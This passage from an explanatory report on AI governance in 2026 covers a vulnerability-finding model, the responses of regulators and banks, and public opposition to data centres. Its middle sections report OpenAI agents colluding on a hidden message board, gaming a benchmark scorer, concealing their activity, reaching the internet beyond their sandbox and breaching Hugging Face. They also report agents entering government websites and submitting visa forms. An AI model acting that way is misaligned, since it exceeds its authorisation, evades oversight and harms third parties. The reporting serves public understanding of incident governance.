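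Other critics distrusted the source of the claims. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that readers should treat the documents companies publish with a new model as advertising. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a fantastic public-relations move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's tests partly answer these criticisms because AISI does not sell the model, but the tests mostly measured the ability to carry out an attack, while Schneier's complaint was about finding flaws.

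The evidence on that point is mixed. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Anthropic acknowledged that many generally available models could find large numbers of flaws, but said they missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse at exploiting them. If these models can already find many of the flaws, restricting Mythos Preview protected the public less than the announcement suggested, and repairs were more urgent.

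### What governments and central banks did

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting in Washington. The chief executives of Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were among them, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Regulators consider all the banks whose heads were called important to the stability of the financial system.

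Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. He also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". In its announcement, Anthropic had set a different condition for release, that it must first develop better safeguards. It was therefore unclear from the first week whether the government or the company would decide on a release.

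Anthropic and the government were already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. That same week, a federal appeals court declined to suspend the label. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the warning to the banks was about the financial system and unrelated to this dispute. The government's two positions did not put anyone under conflicting orders, since it can distrust a company as a supplier and still believe its warning.

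Authorities elsewhere responded almost as quickly. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April. European Central Bank (ECB) supervisors prepared to question banks about their defences, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). According to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, a group of financial authorities from many countries, at the request of Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England.

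On 15 May Britain's Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, issued a joint statement. They judged that current models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and lower cost, and said that firms which had neglected basic security would become increasingly exposed. The statement gathered existing advice and created no new duties. They told firms to repair flaws faster while limiting the risks of doing so, since a hurried repair can take a system down.

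By July the main central banks had chosen different approaches. The ECB gave euro area banks until 31 October to submit plans against AI-enabled attacks, Francesco Canepa reported for Reuters in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. It also postponed a separate survey of banks' technology to give their staff time for this work. Bailey called the ECB's warning sensible but said of his own bank's approach, "It's not about issuing edicts." Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, favoured lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI. These differences fall well short of a governance fracture, since a bank with branches in Frankfurt and London could comply with the regulators in both.

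The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, raised its assessment of cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It called the new capabilities a paradigm shift, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). The ESRB also published scenarios in which smaller banks gradually lose their customers' confidence, and others in which coordinated attacks on payment systems accompany a misinformation campaign. It warned that customers might run from banks that merely seemed less secure than others. Deposit insurance would help less here than in an ordinary bank run, because it protects customers' money but doesn't ensure they can get it in time to pay their rent.

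None of these scenarios had happened when the officials acted. The public could read about urgent meetings, but cards and cash machines kept working, and there was no attack to blame on anyone. The security company VulnCheck later counted 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic. By November, it knew of attackers exploiting only two of them (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). The count leaves out attacks on flaws that Anthropic did not find or has not disclosed. The low number could mean that the precautions worked or that officials had overestimated the danger.

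### Banks without the model

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. By mid-May, other large American banks had access and were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses the model had found, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2026). Banks in the euro area still did not have access.

Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, called the model a "game-changer" in an interview on 13 May (ECB, *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint*, 2026). He said that lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction" and made it more important for banks to act at once. He advised them to search their systems with the AI tools they already had, and to immediately fix minor flaws they would normally leave for a later update. He also suggested watching what banks with access were doing, which is useful but much less so than having the model.

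Michael Theurer of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, told Reinhard Becker of Reuters that the European Commission and European governments should officially ask the company, or rather the United States, to share the technology. According to it-daily's *Banks worried*, German banks knew they had a problem but could not test which of their flaws the model would find. Theurer feared that firms without such tools could come to depend on state help. The Week's *Who's afraid of AI?* reported that in America, the DealBook newsletter also asked what would happen to those without the tool.

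Banks outside the project still benefited, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw in widely used software, every bank that installs the update is safer. But banks also have many programs that they wrote themselves decades ago, which no supplier will repair. The argument for excluding these banks is that each additional user gives attackers another place from which they might steal access or a list of unrepaired flaws. That argument weakens as other developers catch up. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's May results, the same as Mythos Preview a month earlier.

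Euro area banks were still excluded in early July. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider programme with three levels of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Security teams at ordinary businesses, universities and charities can apply for the "Defense" tier, as can maintainers of open-source software. The "Red Team" tier, which only organisations can join, also permits simulated attacks on systems the user has authority to test.

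The access tier greatly affects what a team can do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, through 50 trials of a test that simulates complex cyber operations. For users outside the programme, the model's safeguards blocked every trial at the first request. With Defense access, they blocked 46 trials and the model completed the other four. With Red Team access, they blocked none and the model completed 34.

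The third tier, "Specialized", covers the testing of systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet the tier's members. Theurer's worry about dependence still applies to the most sensitive systems, since a European institution that wants to test them with these models needs American approval.

### More flaws than anyone can repair

AI sped up the search for software flaws far more than the work that follows, and finding a flaw makes no one safer until somebody repairs it. A person must first confirm that the flaw is real, check that nobody has already fixed it, and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then design and test a repair, and every user has to install it.

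By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In a separate search of over 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview rated 6,202 suspected flaws as serious. Experts had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, of which 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic pointed out that it was still early in the 90 days maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, but admitted that it was adding to the load on an overloaded system.

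Companies that own their code can repair flaws faster. Customers of another Anthropic product used it to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they didn't have to report them to anyone else first. By October, Glasswing's partners and Anthropic had found about 135,000 flaws but released just over 9,300 patches, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. The partners' figures came from only 33 organisations, and one patch can repair several flaws, so the share that remained unrepaired is uncertain.

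The open-source record looks worse. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings by November, of which its public ledger listed only 217 as fixed. Nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes had been added to the ledger since September. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells information about software flaws, but its figures come from Anthropic's ledger.

They probably understate the repairs. In September, Patrick Garrity noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repaired flaws while the ledger listed 202. Anthropic had by then told maintainers about fewer than a tenth of its findings, because it was still waiting for people to check most of them. The delay also wasted effort, since maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

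Mistaken or exaggerated reports also take up maintainers' time. Garrity found that, among flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data for a vast number of other programs, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws. Maintainers have to read a wrong report before rejecting it, so a tool that is right half the time can still delay important repairs.

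A hypothetical example shows why repair time matters so much. Attackers and defenders start searching the same program on the same day, and both find a flaw after a week. If the repair takes ten weeks, users are exposed for ten weeks. Defenders would shorten the exposure by six days if they found the flaw on the first day instead of the seventh, but by five weeks if they halved the repair time. Glasswing could fully protect users only if its head start were longer than repairs take, including the time users need to install them.

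In November Anthropic concluded that the customary 90-day wait before publishing a flaw no longer worked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The wait was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the flaw in the meantime, but Anthropic now expects other models to find the same flaws. From January 2027 it will give maintainers 30 days to repair serious ones, with more time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in other companies' software, plans to reach the same limit a year later. A shorter deadline gives slow suppliers a reason to hurry and lets users protect themselves sooner, but volunteer maintainers will have no more hours to spend on repairs. If a repair is not ready after 30 days, attackers will also be able to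 read about the flaw. Anthropic has promised to send a patch with its reports where it can, although maintainers will still have to test it.

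## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the divided government response

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that developers use to share AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself. OpenAI was testing how well these agents could attack software, but no human had told them to break into Hugging Face. The officials who met bankers in April had feared a different kind of attack, in which criminals would use AI to break into companies.

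### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents instead shared an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was one of three people who investigated the incident for METR. Nearly 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

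The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task, but they expected the scoring program to reject it and spent days trying to trick the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they were trying to get around, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

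Some agents recorded doubts in their written reasoning. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but returned to the goal of finding a solution. Another judged it malicious and took no part, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

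The damage was modest. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

The first message on the board dates from 12 May, two months before the attack. In late May a team at OpenAI saw agents using the board and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to an outage in early July did not know the board existed and accidentally wiped it during repairs. They restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had built another. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the breach a failure of alignment, meaning that the model pursued goals its developers did not intend, as much as a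 failure of security.

OpenAI's agents carried out the main attack from 10 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, three days before an alert at OpenAI led the company to investigate. OpenAI connected the alert to the breach on 20 July and disclosed its part the next day. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

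OpenAI then let METR's three investigators work at its offices for a total of six days. It asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That is seven of the 69 days between the first message and the alert. METR's full report (2026), which has the same title as Greenblatt's summary, states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. The investigators could therefore explain the attack well, but had much less chance to examine why OpenAI had missed two months of warnings.

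METR now wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying users, leaving test environments or faking results. A reader on LessWrong suggested that legislators require such investigations above a set severity and give investigators powers like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

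OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. A warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger and might change policy. One of METR's investigators agreed in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, but added that it "might be the last one we get".

### Pauses the companies chose

OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs after the breach and paused some training for two weeks in August. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after the company had blocked internet access and had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

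Outsiders could not easily tell whether the pause had been long enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the attack on Hugging Face was one of many incidents.

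Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. His September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but if it slows down alone, its competitors can overtake it. Amodei's other two proposals therefore need agreements between companies and governments.

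### From "hoax" to accord

President Trump told a technology conference by telephone in mid-September that fears of AI taking over were "all a hoax". He said "we have to be careful" but that this did not mean stopping an industry, according to IBTimes UK. On 29 September he signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and set up a board committee to read the results. The accord leaves open turning these steps into law "over time" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

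On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Trump had just ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", so the name is not a claim about how capable the systems are. Other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. Clayton's first concern was competition with China. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026).

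Within days, the force had an incident to respond to. Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had been unable to load a practice copy of a government form and had found the real one on a State Department website. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the department processed none of them and that Anthropic itself reported the episode. The force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Its leaders warned they would not tolerate delay or "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

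They had no reporting rule to back this up. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force commissioned a report on risks and assigned Michael to design a reporting system, but it did not discuss new laws or rules. Its 120 days end on 12 February 2027. The day after the meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary guidelines for companies on handling incidents during training.

By 12 November Michael reported progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force also discussed how to persuade banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal trouble. A 2015 law already protected companies that shared information about digital threats, but that protection was due to expire in December because Congress had renewed the law only briefly.

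The accord's six signatories accepted some deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. The companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce how their internal controls would work by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

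The deal sets a deadline for hiring an auditor but leaves open what the auditor must check. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the problem is real. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against published accounting rules that also apply to its competitors. If each AI company writes its own controls, one could be far less careful than another and still pass its audit.

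### Congress and the states

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the breach. On 30 September an official at the FTC, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. That investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so it may not have been a response to it. Investigators can compel companies to hand over documents that may explain past incidents, but this does not require companies to report future ones.

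Some members of Congress wanted much more. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January, which made tougher oversight more likely, though Trump could veto their bills.

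California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, already required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. But the act as signed covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face breach injured nobody. Another clause, on models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, might apply, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The act therefore does not clearly cover the breach, even though a developer subject to it called the breach a warning shot.

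The federal government opposed state rules of this kind. Trump signed an order in December 2025 to protect companies from the cost of complying with varying state laws, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. A broader task force, announced on 5 November, took over that work, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The new task force will also coordinate prosecutions over the misuse of AI.

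The case for one national rule is reasonable, since a developer with users in every state would otherwise have to follow many different definitions and deadlines. The case is weaker while the national rule is voluntary, because overturning a state law would then leave no binding rule.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

An OpenAI agent had also entered three Australian government websites in June 2026 while collecting public health data. One was a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. The agent read published information and some private files containing general Medicare data, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI did not notice until August and told the government in September, through a public email inbox. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a further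 nine-day delay inside the government. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Altman that month, a week before the government formally learned of the breach.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of the developer's role | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 21 July | 11 days from the start |
| Australian websites | June | September | About 3 months |
| American visa forms | May and August | October | About 5 months from the first |

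The delay was shortest for the only one of these incidents that the victim had already announced. Three cases cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest why a government might not want to rely on developers to notice and report their own accidents.

An Australian parliamentary committee established in August was already studying AI. OpenAI admitted to the committee that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). On 12 October the committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted companies to show new models to security agencies early as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the committee that the company would support compulsory incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety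 checks of AI companies* (2026).

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate government review. He promised a regulator that could test models and impose large penalties, and his ministers would consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent certain harms by its AI. The recommendations are worded more softly than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes Recommendation 3 as asking the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which a government can accept without ever requiring a report. The government did not publish the review's findings. Albanese expected national standards on how companies should notify the government by the end of 2026, and his government planned an AI safety law for 2027.

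OpenAI will probably face no penalty for the June breach. Australian police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and the agent appears to have broken no existing law. Criminal law often depends on what a person knew or intended, so it is hard to apply when the person in charge did not know what the agent was doing.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

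After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

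Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to VOA, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement. Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" during the visit.

A working channel could be useful even without a treaty. Four days after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. Suppose the victim had been a Chinese state bank, and investigators had traced the attack to American computers on the first day. Chinese officials could easily have concluded that the United States was attacking them, and American officials who denied it would not yet have known what had happened. A channel would give both sides a way to ask for time. It would not help them find the cause faster, since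 only the developer could examine its own agents' records.

### Whether governance fractured

Two of the three signs of governance fracture were mild or absent. Official accounts did conflict, since the president dismissed the danger in September and his own task force was working on it a month later. But no developer received incompatible orders. A company could join the accord, tell the task force about an accident and comply with California's law. No government took emergency action outside its normal powers, and OpenAI's pauses were voluntary.

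Loss of compliance is harder to judge. According to CNA, OpenAI and other companies disclosed many incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. That would be a serious loss of compliance if the companies had ignored a legal duty to report promptly, but for most of these incidents there was no clear duty of that kind. Because companies can't disobey a rule that doesn't exist, this sign can miss a government's failure to act.

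The dispute between Washington and the states is ordinary disagreement in a federal system. Each side has lawful powers, and the courts can settle conflicts between them. A better test of government failure is whether any public authority could have discovered the accident and stopped it. In July the authorities depended on Hugging Face to notice the attack and on OpenAI to find the cause. Australia's government did not know for about three months that an agent had been inside its websites. Governments failed that test because they had never acquired the necessary powers and expertise, not because they had lost control of powers they already had.

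### Fast reactions and weak promises

Institutions moved quickly by their own standards. OpenAI published a technical report five weeks after admitting its role, and METR and Redwood published their own investigation the same day. The White House had its accord ten weeks after that admission, and Australia accepted a full set of reforms within two months of learning about its own breach. Laws often take years, but voluntary measures can start before legislators agree on what an "incident" is, and companies can revise them when the technology changes.

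Most of the results were still promises in December 2026. The administration had not announced any mandatory reporting, Australia had not passed its law, and the signatories of the accord faced no specific penalty for breaking it. Companies also wrote many of their own commitments, so they had an incentive to promise what they already planned to do.

Such promises are partly enforceable. The FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers, for instance by advertising an audit that never took place. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, and American law punishes companies that mislead investors. These laws deter false claims about safety, but they allow a company to rely on a weak audit as long as it describes the audit honestly.

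The US response was therefore quick but had little legal force. The accord would deserve more credit if a company delayed a profitable model because one of the new auditors reported a serious problem. Hiring the auditors by 31 December would be much weaker evidence that the accord works.

### Why public life carried on

The attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of AI agents caused little visible disorder. Most people had no reason to change what they did that day. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customers' data or the operation of its products. Hugging Face mainly serves developers, and the main attack was over before the company told the public. Buying food or withdrawing cash would not have protected anyone, so people had no reason to rush to act before their neighbours, as they do in a bank run.

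It also helped that OpenAI accepted responsibility. The public had known about the breach for five days without knowing that OpenAI was responsible, but the damage was too small for a search for culprits to matter much. The breach might have been more socially dangerous if nobody had claimed it and politicians had blamed a foreign government or a minority group.

The details came out slowly. OpenAI disclosed its role in July, described the agents' message board at a security conference in early August, and published its full report three weeks later. By the time people could read how the agents had worked together, they already knew that the attack had ended and roughly what it had damaged. The Australian case was closer to ordinary life because it involved a health system. But the private files contained general data, and Albanese described the breach as minor.

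The same agents, with no greater skill, could have caused far more fear by disabling a payroll company for a week. Disorder depends heavily on which system fails and how many people need it at the time, so the calm in July is weak evidence of how people would react to a worse accident.

The breach affected politics. AFP reported in October that voters were pressing lawmakers to curb AI or slow its development because they feared it would take jobs and upend society. The incidents at OpenAI had strengthened those concerns, according to the report (AFP, via Khaleej Times).

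## Public opposition to AI in 2026 and its political effects

Most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults that the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, carried out from 17 to 23 February. In it, 63% said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". No single release or accident had caused this concern, although the summer's incidents added to it.

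### Jobs, companies and regulators

Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on their own lives. In the February survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. For their own lives, the figures were 31% and 23%. Similarly, far more people expect AI to make work scarce than fear for their own jobs.

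Many Americans want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it can do so effectively. Pew also found that 67% of people had "not too much" or no confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share with as little confidence in American companies' ability to develop and use AI responsibly was 59%, the same as in 2024. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports a September 2025 Gallup finding that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

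### Party, age and class

A party divide over AI has opened recently. In November 2025, Pew reported that nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But the parties differ in their confidence in federal regulation. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in it, and by February 2026 the figures were 61% and 74%. Much of this shift probably reflects the change of president, because people tend to trust a government run by their own party. The parties also now differ in their distrust of companies, which was equal in 2024. The change of president explains less of that gap, but Democrats may have come to associate the industry with Trump.

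Data centres, which house the computers that run AI and other online services, are unpopular in both parties. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by the researchers who ran the poll, reports an August survey of 1,000 adults. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, includes a question to registered voters about politicians. The table combines these results with those from February. Its last row groups voters by their preferred candidate's party.

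| Answer | Survey | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | February | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | February | 59% | 53% | 65% |
| Oppose a data centre in their community | August | 65% | 52% | 76% |
| Dislike leaders who support data centres nearby | October | 61% | 44% | 75% |

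Only 14% of Republican voters liked such leaders, while 42% neither liked nor disliked them, so the two parties' voters differ more in how strongly they feel than in which side they take.

Young adults use AI the most, yet 48% of people under 30 expected it to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over. Unfamiliarity therefore cannot be the main reason for the hostility. The Week reported that the audience at a University of Arizona graduation in May booed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, when he described the coming "technological transformation".

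There is little evidence on how opposition to AI varies by class. Pew's report has chapters on age, gender and race but none on income or education. An October poll by Ohio Northern University found little difference between cities, suburbs and farming areas in Ohio, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), but where people live is a poor proxy for class. These surveys cannot show whether office workers or factory workers are angrier.

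### The campaign against data centres

Data centres are easier to protest against than AI models in a company's laboratory because they need land, water, electricity and usually a permit from local officials. In Trenton, Ohio, Barry Blankenship began leading a group of opponents after developers proposed two projects near his home. Conserve Ohio, a coalition of lawyers and other residents, helped more than a dozen communities write ballot measures, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

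Communities in ten states voted on data centres on 3 November. Counts of the measures range from 41 to 47. By the highest count, voters had restricted data centres in 44 of the 47 cases, with two results outstanding, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

The restrictions differed greatly, as the libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out. The measure that Harwood's voters rejected would only have required public hearings. One measure in Maine stopped construction for 180 days, while one in Kansas banned the data centres that use the most water for ten years, a ban that only another public vote can lift. Of Ohio's 21 local issues, 11 were proposed bans, which passed with about 73% support on average, according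 to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a data centre for Meta.

These votes are a poor guide to national opinion. Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes on the measures, 77% of them for restrictions, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, written for an advocacy group that welcomed the results. By comparison, nearly 4.6 million people voted for governor in Ohio alone. The places that held a vote were also often those where opponents had already organised. The national surveys avoid this problem and still find a clear majority against.

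Conserve Ohio's next aim is much harder to reach. It wants to amend the state constitution in 2027 to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. It began collecting signatures in April and had about 150,000 by mid-November, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). The number it needs depends on turnout, and November's record turnout raised it from 413,387 to more than 459,000. At its current pace of about 20,000 a month, the group would need another 15 months and miss the 2027 ballot. The November results may bring more volunteers, but officials will reject some signatures as invalid.

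State governments may act sooner. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, promised a moratorium with conditions, and Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, promised an immediate one. Greg Abbott, the Republican Hinojosa defeated, had already paused new connections to the Texas grid during an energy audit. Most Ohio projects that already have permits will go ahead.

The August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental harm came up in 28% of answers, damage to quality of life in 15% and higher utility bills in 10%. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the AI industry. Most objections would therefore apply to any large, noisy facility that used a lot of water and electricity. Opinions of AI still matter, because voters who thought it would help society were more open to having a data centre nearby, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the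 2026 elections* (2026).

The industry responds mainly with economic arguments. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce credited data centres with $9.1 billion of the state's economy and 69,600 jobs in 2025. The job total includes construction jobs, which end when the building is finished, but the noise and demand for electricity continue after that.

### Isolated violence

In early April, someone fired about 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". His son was at home, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO’s Home* (2026).

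On 10 April a man threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan. Federal authorities accused him of also trying to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters, according to 444's *Molotov-koktéllal támadt az OpenAI vezetőjének otthonára egy texasi férfi* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Reuters report. The suspect had published essays warning that AI would exterminate humanity, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026). PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, condemned the attack. He had posted 34 messages on its public chat server, and a moderator had warned him about one, but the group said he had no other involvement.

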